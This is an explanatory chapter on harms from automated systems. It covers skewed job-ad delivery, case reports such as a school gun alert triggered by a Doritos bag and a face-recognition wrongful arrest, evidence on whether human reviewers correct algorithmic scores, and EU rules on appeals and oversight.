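### Predicted clicks and the price of attention

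Adverts can fail to reach a group because the platform expects its members not to click, or because reaching them costs more. Outsiders can't always tell which is the cause. In a hypothetical auction, an employer offers $1 per click on an advert for a warehouse job, and the platform fills each viewing with the advert it expects to earn the most from.

Suppose an employer bids $1 per click on an advert for a warehouse job, and the platform predicts that 2 percent of men and 1 percent of women will click. Showing the advert is then worth 2 cents per man and 1 cent per woman. If rival advertisers offer 1.5 cents to reach either, only men see the job. Now suppose the platform predicts a click rate of 1.5 percent for both, so the advert is worth 1.5 cents per person. If shops selling cosmetics and baby clothes have pushed the price of reaching women to 2 cents, while reaching men costs 1 cent,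 again only men see it. Better predictions might help in the first case, but in the second the difference comes from rival bids, so there is no prediction about women and warehouse work to correct.

Ali and colleagues tested the effects of budget and content separately. When they ran the same advert with the same target audience but different budgets, the share of men among the people reached ranged from over 55 percent at very low budgets to under 45 percent at high ones, as one would expect if women cost more to reach. They then kept the budget and target audience the same and changed the content. Bodybuilding adverts reached audiences that were over 80 percent male, and cosmetics adverts reached audiences that were over 90 percent female.

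Changing the content therefore moved the share of men by more than 70 percentage points, and changing the budget moved it by a little over 10. These adverts were chosen to be stereotyped, so content may have a smaller effect for ordinary adverts. Price alone can also have a large effect. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites an earlier study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which gender-neutral adverts for science and technology jobs went mostly to men because women were more expensive to reach.

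Ali and colleagues tested whether the effect of content came from real clicks, with the platform sending an advert to more men after men responded to it. They made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98 percent transparent, so people saw a blank white square but the image file still held the picture. Facebook delivered these adverts to significantly different audiences. Viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so the platform's software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

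Even perfect predictions would not make the delivery fair. If women do click on adverts for lumber jobs less often, a system that maximizes clicks will show women fewer of them, even women who would have applied. This is a target mismatch, because the system predicts clicks correctly but the employer wanted everyone qualified to hear about the job. Enforcing equal delivery would then lose the advertiser some clicks.

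### Paying to correct the skew

After the US housing department sued over skewed delivery, Meta, which owns Facebook, agreed to build a correction called the Variance Reduction System. The system adjusts delivery of housing, job and credit adverts so that the people who see an advert resemble the eligible audience in age, gender and race. According to Corpus and Koenecke, it raises costs and gives advertisers little extra control. It can't help an agency that wants to reach Spanish speakers, for example, or one whose target is a town's population rather than its Facebook users.

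Advertisers can instead divide one campaign into several, each with its own audience and budget. If women cost twice as much to reach as men, an advertiser who wants to reach equal numbers of each can spend two thirds of the money on the women's campaign. This corrects for both price and predicted clicks, because the women's advert no longer competes with the men's for the same budget. Corpus and Koenecke report an earlier test in which this method gave advertisers more control than Meta's system at a lower cost.

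Corpus and Koenecke worked with a state agency that was using Google search adverts to promote help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, because women in the state were less likely to own businesses. Records from April to November 2024 showed that the adverts consistently went more to users Google labelled male.

Correcting the skew was harder because Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and advertisers can target only the first two directly. Separate campaigns for men and women would have excluded everyone Google couldn't classify. These users are more likely to be non-binary or to have small online footprints, which are associated with low income. The researchers designed a split that included them, and in early 2025 it reduced the skew. It cost more than ignoring gender but less than targeting every group separately.

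An employer in the United States can't simply copy this method. To prevent deliberate exclusion, platforms no longer let advertisers there select audiences for job, housing or credit ads by gender or other demographic traits. This also stops an employer from setting aside money to reach the women the auction leaves out.

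## Case reports of people harmed by a misreading

A case report traces what happened to one person, from the system's input to the harm, using court filings, official inquiries, company statements and interviews. Audits of adverts or hospital scores cover thousands of people but rarely record what happened to any one of them afterwards. The five cases below involve a gun detector, two image filters, an advertising system and a face search, and context was lost in a different way in each.

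### A gun alert that staff had cancelled

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting for a ride home outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Their football coach had given them Doritos after practice. A security camera filmed one of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, holding something. Gun Detect, a program from the Virginia company Omnilert that searches video for objects resembling firearms, processed the footage and raised an alert. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the students' allegation that the program put the probability of a gun at 90 percent.

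Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that the bag alone had not set off the alert. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the inspector general attributed the alert to "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle". Allen was holding an item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. Omnilert's spokesman also mentioned the lighting and the colouring of the bag.

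The case therefore began as a visual error by the program. A clearer view of Allen's hand would have been enough to correct it, without any information about who he was or why he was there.

People had several chances to catch the mistake. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image first and passed it on. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police liaison had reviewed and cancelled it. Under the district's rules, the response should have ended there. But principals also receive the alerts, for information only. At 7:17 Kenwood's principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23 in response to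 a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

As worded, the report no longer mentioned that the warning came from software or that the people responsible for checking it had withdrawn it. It was this second error, a misread output, that brought armed police to the school. Without the call at 7:17, Allen would probably never have heard about the alert.

The inspector general found that the notifications' design had contributed. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and paused the video to enlarge it. Zooming in on a phone could cause a user to miss the cancellation message. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but had no attendance records to prove it.

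*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarizes the students' complaint about the stop, in which they say that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, then ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. As the officers left, one thanked the boys for not running away, since "that would have been a real problem". Allen's grandfather told The Banner that Allen later went into therapy and avoided the benches where the stop had happened.

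Omnilert and the district said at first that the technology had worked as intended. The county police said their officers had responded proportionately to the information they had. The district later accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which included training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts. The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and a court order against using the system until the county has proper procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations, according to Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, a page by the civil rights group representing them. Omnilert replied in a press statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), that it was "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced". No court has yet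 ruled on the claims.

All four students are Black, and Allen's grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no evidence of bias and noted that the software analyzes moving objects and does not factor in race or gender. But software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one group, for example if its cameras capture dark skin poorly in low light. Comparing false alarm rates for Black and white students would test this directly. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white boys, which testing the software cannot answer.

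Another Maryland district, Charles County, uses the same product but sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director told The Banner that the district had had no false positives. But he also described contacting parents whose children had been carrying toy weapons, so he evidently does not count those alerts as false. Sending alerts only to the security team would not have prevented the visual error at Kenwood, but it would have kept a cancelled alert from reaching the principal.

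### Medical photographs reported as abuse

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen and painful. A nurse asked the family to send photographs before a video appointment, and the doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribe antibiotics. The father's phone had automatically copied the pictures to his Google account. Two days later Google disabled the account for "harmful content". Kashmir Hill reported the case in the New York Times in August 2022, identifying the father only as Mark.

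Google looks for child abuse images by comparing files with digital fingerprints of images that investigators already know, and by using a classifier to find new ones. Mark's photographs were new, so only the classifier could have flagged them. A human reviewer then agreed with the label. Google reported Mark to the national clearing house for such material, and the San Francisco police obtained warrants for his data.

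Unlike the gun detector, the classifier correctly identified what was in the picture. The photo showed a young child's genitals in close-up, and in a stranger's possession it could well have been evidence of a crime. The nurse's request and the doctor's appointment made it a medical record, but neither appeared in the image, so more accurate image recognition would not have supplied the missing context.

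Google's staff could have corrected the decision when Mark appealed and explained the infection. They were right to be cautious, since an abuser could tell the same story. But the police had access to far more of Mark's records, and their investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark appealed again with the police report, and Google still refused to restore the account. By then Google was treating the label as a judgment on his conduct, so in the later stages of the case it was also misreading the classifier's output.

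Mark lost his contacts, years of email, photographs of his son's early life, and his phone number, which was also with Google. The investigator had tried to reach him, but his phone number and email address no longer worked.

Google stood by its decision. It told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs, and that a later search of the account had found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video and could no longer open it, but thought it sounded like a private family moment. As evidence, the video had the same weakness as the photographs, because its meaning depended on who the people were and why someone had filmed them.

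### Breast-cancer symptoms removed as nudity

In October 2020 a woman in Brazil posted an image on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms with short descriptions, and five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to detect nudity flagged the post, and Instagram removed it automatically.

The reason for the nudity was written on the image in Portuguese, and the background was the pink of the annual awareness campaign. The company's rules expressly allowed uncovered nipples for this purpose. The input therefore contained the fact that would have changed the decision, but the system failed to use it. The classifier had also learned to find nudity in general, while the decision required finding nudity that the rules prohibited, so even a perfect nudity detector would have flagged the post.

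The user appealed to the company, then took the case to the Oversight Board, a body that Facebook, Instagram's owner, had set up to review its moderation decisions. Facebook did not call the removal a mistake or restore the post until December, after the Board had selected the case. It then asked the Board to drop the case, since there was nothing left to decide.

The Board refused, and in January 2021 it overturned the original removal. It pointed out that the system had failed to recognize the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese, and that a human reviewer could have corrected the error. It also found that inaccurate automation affects women more here, because the rules treat male and female nipples differently. It recommended better detection of text on images and a right to human review of automated removals. Facebook (now Meta) later improved how Instagram recognizes posts about breast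 cancer.

The direct harm to the user was mild compared with Mark's. Her post was missing for the rest of the awareness month and several weeks after. Women who might have recognized a symptom in the post may have been harmed more, but nobody can identify them.

### Baby adverts after a stillbirth

Gillian Brockell, a journalist at the Washington Post, was pregnant in 2018. She searched for maternity clothes, clicked on adverts for them and used pregnancy hashtags on Instagram, and advertising systems showed her adverts for baby products. Her son was stillborn. The adverts kept coming, even though she had searched for "baby not moving" and announced his death to her friends online. In an open letter to technology companies that December, she asked why systems that could detect her pregnancy had not also detected that it had ended.

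The original inference that Brockell was pregnant was correct, and the adverts probably suited her until a later event made them cruel. Outsiders cannot tell whether information about that event never reached the advertising systems or reached them and made no difference.

She tried to correct them herself by hiding the adverts. The menu of reasons had no option for what had happened, and she chose "It's not relevant to me". She then began to see adverts for nursing bras and pushchairs, and concluded that the system had taken her answer to mean she had given birth. That is plausible, but her account isn't enough to confirm it, because advertisers might have timed those products to her due date whatever she clicked.

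Accuracy is a poor guide to harm in a case like this. Fewer than one in a hundred American pregnancies end in stillbirth, so a system that assumes every late pregnancy leads to a baby will nearly always be right. If engineers train it to predict clicks, a grieving parent who ignores a pushchair advert counts the same as someone who ignores it because they already own one. Click records don't measure pain, so the system has a target mismatch as well as missing context.

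Rob Goldman, then Facebook's vice-president for advertising, publicly apologized to Brockell. He said users could already block adverts on some painful subjects, including parenting, and that the setting needed improvement. This remedy required a bereaved woman to know about the setting and look for it.

### A face match treated as an identification

Between April and May 2025, someone used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota. Police in Fargo used face-recognition software to find a suspect and identified Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, according to charging documents described in FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. Those documents refer to surveillance video, while IBTimes UK's *AI News* reports that the search used a photograph from a fake ID and that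 the software was Clearview AI.

A face search compares one picture with a large collection and returns the people who look most like it. This is a reasonable way to get a lead, but it does not show that any of them is the person in the picture. A match can be weak evidence even when the error rate per comparison is very low. In a hypothetical case, a detective looking for a thief searches a database of 10 million people with software that wrongly matches a stranger once in every million comparisons. The search will return about ten strangers. If the thief is in the database too, each of the roughly eleven matches has about a 1 in 11 chance of being the thief, before any other evidence. If the thief is not in the database, all of the matches are innocent.

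Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months* reports that the detective checked the result against Lipps's social media and driving licence photographs. This check adds little, because the software chose the eleven people in the example for their resemblance to the thief and most of them would pass it. Useful corroboration has to come from something other than the face, such as where the suspect was that day. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* reports that Lipps's bank records put her more than 1,200 miles from Fargo at the time of the alleged crimes.

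US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after four children, she told WITN (*Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime*, 2026). She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. Nobody interviewed her properly until 19 December, 158 days after the arrest. She says a five-minute conversation with a detective about where she had been was then enough to free her, according to A&E Crime + Investigation. She left jail on Christmas Eve. The Jerusalem Post reports that prosecutors had dropped the charges without prejudice, which means they could bring them again.

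The software apparently worked as intended and found a similar face. Its input did not include Lipps's location, but face searches are not designed to check alibis. The mistake came afterwards, when police treated a resemblance as an identification. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a misread output, and the detective could have corrected the mistake by asking for Lipps's bank records before requesting a warrant.

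Fargo's police at first said they had used the right safeguards, but in March 2026 their chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted mistakes. He had learned only the week before that the match came from a nearby police department's software, not a state database (MPR News, 2026). *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that he apologized to the community but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. His interim successor said the initial investigation "could have been more complete" and that the department now had a formal policy on face recognition.

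Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). She says she still has panic attacks and fears for her liberty. By early December the city had asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

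Florida police arrested a man named Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. He told them that he had been more than 300 miles away, but they relied on a face match to reject his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The match should have prompted officers to check his story. Dillon was later cleared, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit against the police.

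### What single cases can and cannot establish

A well-documented case can prove that a harm occurred and show how. At Kenwood, timestamps show that the alert was cancelled eleven minutes before the principal's call, so slow review cannot explain the armed response. Ordinary accuracy figures would not have shown this, because a log of alerts would record the incident as a false alarm that staff caught within two minutes, which looks like a success.

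The evidence for these cases varies in strength. An independent investigation examined the school case, and a published decision records that the company conceded its mistake in the Instagram case. Brockell's letter is good evidence of what she saw on her screen but weak evidence of the cause. The accounts of the police stop at Kenwood come mainly from the students, who are now suing.

Individual cases can't show how often such harm occurs. The students say in their complaint that more than 99 percent of Omnilert's alerts in the county were false positives. According to the inspector general's figures, as Matthews reports them, Omnilert's staff filtered out 96 percent of what the software flagged, and fewer than 1 percent of the alerts they forwarded required police. That means about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reached the schools, and fewer than four required police. Some of the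 rest were replica weapons or other objects worth a closer look, so they were not all mistakes by the software.

These figures also cast doubt on the alleged 90 percent score. If it were a calibrated probability, nine in ten alerts with that score would show a real gun. Assuming that a real gun always requires police, alerts with that score could make up at most about 1 percent of those forwarded. Either scores that high are very rare, or the score is not the probability that an alert shows a real gun.

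Even these counts do not show how many students police have stopped over a false alert, or how many guns the system has missed. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit in which a student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 alleges that the software was running but failed to detect the gunman's weapon. A school that read about only one of these cases might raise its alert threshold in response to the false alert at Kenwood, or lower it in response to the alleged miss in Nashville.

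The number of known wrongful arrests involving face recognition is uncertain. Tom's Hardware called Lipps at least the ninth American wrongfully arrested this way, while CBS News counted more than a dozen. Sources also disagree about Dillon. CBS News calls him Richard and dates his arrest to 2023, whereas a list published by the ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, calls him Robert "Dillion" and gives August 2024. Even a more complete list would not give a rate without the number of searches police ran and the number of arrests that followed. People who could prove where they were are also overrepresented among the known cases. Someone who was at home alone that day, paid for everything in cash and accepted a plea bargain might never appear on any list.

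A case also can't show whether people working without the software would have done better. At Kenwood, Omnilert's monitoring staff wrongly approved the image, and three officials correctly rejected it. Omnilert's spokesman said that the object still looks like a gun to most people, while Allen, who saw the image on the night, said "It looked like a bag of chips". The company won't release the image, citing privacy. A fair test would mix such images with pictures of real guns and show them to trained reviewers who did not know which were which. For Fargo, the comparison would be with how often detectives arrested the wrong person in fraud cases where they worked from a bank teller's memory or an anonymous tip.

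## Whether human review and appeals restore the missing context

People often propose preventing such harm by having a person check the machine's output before anyone acts on it. Google did this with Mark's photographs, and its reviewer agreed with the classifier, presumably after seeing the same images without knowing about the nurse's request. Review can restore missing context only if the reviewer has a fact the model lacked and can act on it. The most detailed evidence on how often that happens comes from child protection in one American county.

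### Wrong scores on the screen

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse or neglect. State law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations. For the rest, a call worker and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records such as earlier reports, jail stays and mental health treatment, but not what the caller says. One model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years, and another whether the child would enter foster care. Staff saw one number from 1 to 20, the highest score either model gave any child in the report. A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which a supervisor could override.

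Until December 2017, faulty database queries turned some of the inputs into zeros, so the tool sometimes showed a wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used these errors to test whether staff followed wrong scores, since showing staff false scores on purpose would have been unethical. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions staff had made. Most of the scores shown had been right or nearly right.

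When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff sent investigators to almost 60 percent of the families whose score should have been higher and to about 30 percent of the others. Investigators, who did not see the scores, opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory flag, the share investigated hardly changed with the displayed score, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

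Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all reports flagged as mandatory and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since a report that should have scored 17 is not low-risk.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results partly to staff still having access to the county's records, where the family's history was correct. The staff had also learned the job before the score existed. But the data don't show that anyone recognised a wrong score, because a worker who read the file first and gave the score little weight would have produced the same pattern. The fault lasted well over a year, so good decisions on individual families evidently did not help the county find it quickly.

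### The racial gap with and without staff

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with those the tool would have made alone, if the county had investigated every child who scored 15 or more. The gap between Black and white children was 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 points for staff using it. The county then supplied corrected data, and the same team repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the corrected figures.

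| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The comparison is not quite even, because relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of about 59 percent of these children, while staff investigated 47 percent. Cheng and colleagues chose the cut-off of 15 partly because it matched the number of real investigations, but in the corrected data the two no longer match. The difference in volume doesn't explain the whole result, though. Under the tool alone, Black children would have been 36 percent more likely than white children to be investigated, compared with 16 percent more likely under staff decisions.

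The correction also reversed the result on accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent. In the corrected analysis, the tool was right for 48.4 percent and staff for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from the data which was more accurate. The measure is also poor, because it counts an investigation as right if the child later enters foster care or someone soon reports the child again, and an investigation can itself lead to foster care.

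The table's first two rows suggest that the tool barely changed the gap. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found a larger effect in 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children. Afterwards the gap shrank by 3.3 points, mostly among high-risk reports, where investigation was the default. Judged by later removals from home, errors in both directions fell for Black and white children. Their study covers more years and later versions of the tool, which may explain why they found a larger effect. They also assume that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool, and two of the three helped develop it.

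Cheng's team found that staff corrected the tool when it compared their decisions with those of the tool acting alone. Rittenhouse's team instead used the staff's own earlier decisions as the baseline, and found that the tool corrected staff. Both findings can be true because the baselines differ. But the second counts against the assumption that more human discretion always protects minorities, since the gap narrowed most where the county had limited discretion.

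### What staff knew about the families

Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed 13 staff members. In one report, a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's prescribed psychiatric medicine. The tool recommended no investigation, but the caseworker wanted one because the allegation was serious and there had been a similar report before. In another, the tool gave the maximum score of 20 to a family with a long history of using county services. The caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so there was little for an investigator to do. A third caseworker described families that the county had just investigated and cleared, but that got high scores when an anonymous caller repeated the same allegation.

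The model lacked these facts, but staff also disagreed with what it was designed to predict. They wanted to know whether a child was safe now, whereas the tool predicted events over two years. Six caseworkers and three supervisors thought it scored families too high if they had used a lot of public services, since wealthier parents see private therapists, whose services don't appear in county records. The county replied in its documentation that receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families. One supervisor thought both claims could be true if other records, such as criminal ones, raised the same families' scores.

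The interviews took place in 2021, three years after the decisions in the table. By then, a newer version of the tool was in use. The interviews offer a plausible explanation for the smaller gap but can't show how much each kind of knowledge contributed to it.

A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that such knowledge helps children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied another American county, where teams of about five social workers discuss each report. For randomly chosen families in a sample of 4,681, the teams could look up a similar score from 1 to 20 and were free to ignore it. Children in that group had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the county investigated no more families overall.

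The teams' notes suggest that a quick summary of the family's past left them more time to discuss what had changed, which was not in the model's data. They did not simply investigate more high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone, but nobody has tested this directly because the county could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide. With the score available, workers investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, and the researchers detected no resulting rise in harm. That finding is less certain because only 4 percent of the sample was Black.

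### Deferring to wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Other experiments have been less reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but experts who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice at a rate of about 7 percent. Some of them might have changed their answers anyway after two weeks. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical studies with rates between 6 and 11 percent.

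The experts gave the AI's number nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. An expert who first said 40 percent and then saw the AI's estimate of 60 would typically end up close to 50. Time pressure made the errors from harmful switches larger, but it did not make those switches more common. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

People can also err by ignoring good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook a problem because a system fails to flag it, which is the danger when a sepsis model gives no alert.

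The choice of participants affects these results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found excessive deference to AI and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. The four that did not find it all used experts doing tasks like those in their jobs. Three other studies of experts doing such tasks did find excessive deference, but the evidence was much weaker.

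Review can also reduce an algorithm's bias without removing it. In a recruiting study, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), an AI's suggested candidates scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness, where higher is better. The candidates recruiters picked from those suggestions scored 0.791, and those recruiters found by hand scored 0.813. The fairest results came from searches that recruiters made after looking at the suggestions.

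### Information, time, authority and feedback

The child-protection staff had the call and, in Allegheny, the original records. The pathologists had only the image the AI had already analysed, so they could apply their training but had no new facts about the patient. A content moderator who sees only Ana's words is in the same position and will probably hide her joke too.

Extra information does not help a reviewer who has no time to look at it. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI, and they corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Nurses who get dozens of false sepsis alerts for each true one face a similar effort every time they investigate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a person who must approve every decision tends to approve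 them without proper scrutiny as the volume grows.

Reviewers need the authority to overrule the system, and their decision has to reach whoever acts on it. Allegheny's supervisors could cancel a "mandatory" investigation and often did. At Kenwood High School, officials cancelled the gun alert, but the principal missed the cancellation.

Feedback is the hardest of these conditions to judge, because the studies above were not designed to isolate its effect. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that before the tool arrived, Allegheny's call screeners never learned what happened to the families they had assessed, which left them little chance to improve. Without that feedback, a reviewer cannot find out when to trust a score. Experience of working without a score may partly make up for this. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of a child-abuse hotline, newer workers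 kept closer to the score than senior colleagues who had once worked without it. If that earlier experience does help, staff may become worse at catching errors as the senior workers leave.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

An appeal lets the affected person supply the missing fact. The EU's Digital Services Act gives social media users the right to challenge a moderation decision, first with the platform and then before an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions to platforms, which reversed 30 percent of them. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed.

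Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received over 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, accepted 12,400 and decided about 10,300, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Decisions made after seeing the content | Number | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Content the platform removed | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content the platform left up | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended accounts | fewer than 150 | 35% |
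| All | 2,907 | 59% |

In the other 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content, so the Centre found for the user by default. Counting these decisions would raise the overturn rate from 59 to 88 percent, although nobody had checked whether the platform was wrong. Most of these cases concerned suspended accounts, where the user often has the most to lose.

In some of the overturned decisions, the platform had misapplied its own rules. A Czech photographer appealed after Facebook removed an artistic nude in which both nipples were blurred, as its rules require. The Centre sided with the photographer, and Facebook restored the picture about three months after the appeal. But the Centre's decisions are not binding, and platforms often don't say whether they have followed them. The Centre also refuses disputes about child abuse material, so a European parent in Mark's position could not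 use it.

The Commission's totals and the Centre's don't distinguish automated decisions from those made by moderators, so they show how often a second review changed the result but not how often people corrected an automated decision.

### Why reversals are not an error rate

A reversal rate covers only the decisions that somebody appealed. Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts, and their appeal reviewers never make a mistake.

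| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 50,000 (5%) | 400,000 (40%) |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 10,000 (20% appeal) | 4,000 (1% appeal) |
| Appeals against correct removals | 19,000 (2% appeal) | 12,000 (2% appeal) |
| Share of appeals reversed | 34% | 25% |

Platform B makes eight times as many errors as Platform A but has a lower reversal rate. Perhaps its appeal form is hard to find, or is available only in a language that many affected users don't read. Platform A was correct in 95 percent of its removals, despite its 34 percent reversal rate.

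Real reviewers also make mistakes. If Platform A's reviewers saw only the text the classifier saw and missed half of the wrong removals, the platform's reversal rate would fall to 17 percent even though the original decisions were no better.

The Centre's figures also depend on who brings the disputes. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or promote accurate reporting brought over 1,000 of the disputes about content left up. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 68 percent of these, and in 84 percent of those from one Slovak group. Such organisations probably choose clear violations, so the figures do not show that platforms wrongly leave up most reported posts.

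To estimate an error rate, a platform would have to randomly sample all its decisions, including those nobody appealed, and give reviewers the surrounding thread and the poster's explanation. Appeals are still useful for finding kinds of error the platform had not thought to look for. The 50 million reversals also show that mistaken or abandoned decisions are numerous, whatever their share of the total.

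### What EU law requires in December 2026

Some laws already let people contest automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions, such as refusing a loan, that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can generally ask for human intervention, explain their side and contest the result. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must have qualified staff supervise their handling of complaints and may not leave it entirely to software.

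Article 14 of the AI Act would require companies to act before anyone complains, by designing high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the temptation to defer to the machine. This duty is not yet in force because an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amendment received final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

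Most of the act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Its original bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and further bans followed on 2 December 2026. The postponement came partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. The first appeared only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment delayed them without fixing them.

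Overseers will have a difficult job once Article 14 applies. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that they must protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy. Even if a hiring tool meets the fairness metric its vendor chose, the employer's overseer must still ask whether the result breaks EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. The overseer must also judge whether a decision was biased, possibly without knowing what the right decision would have been.
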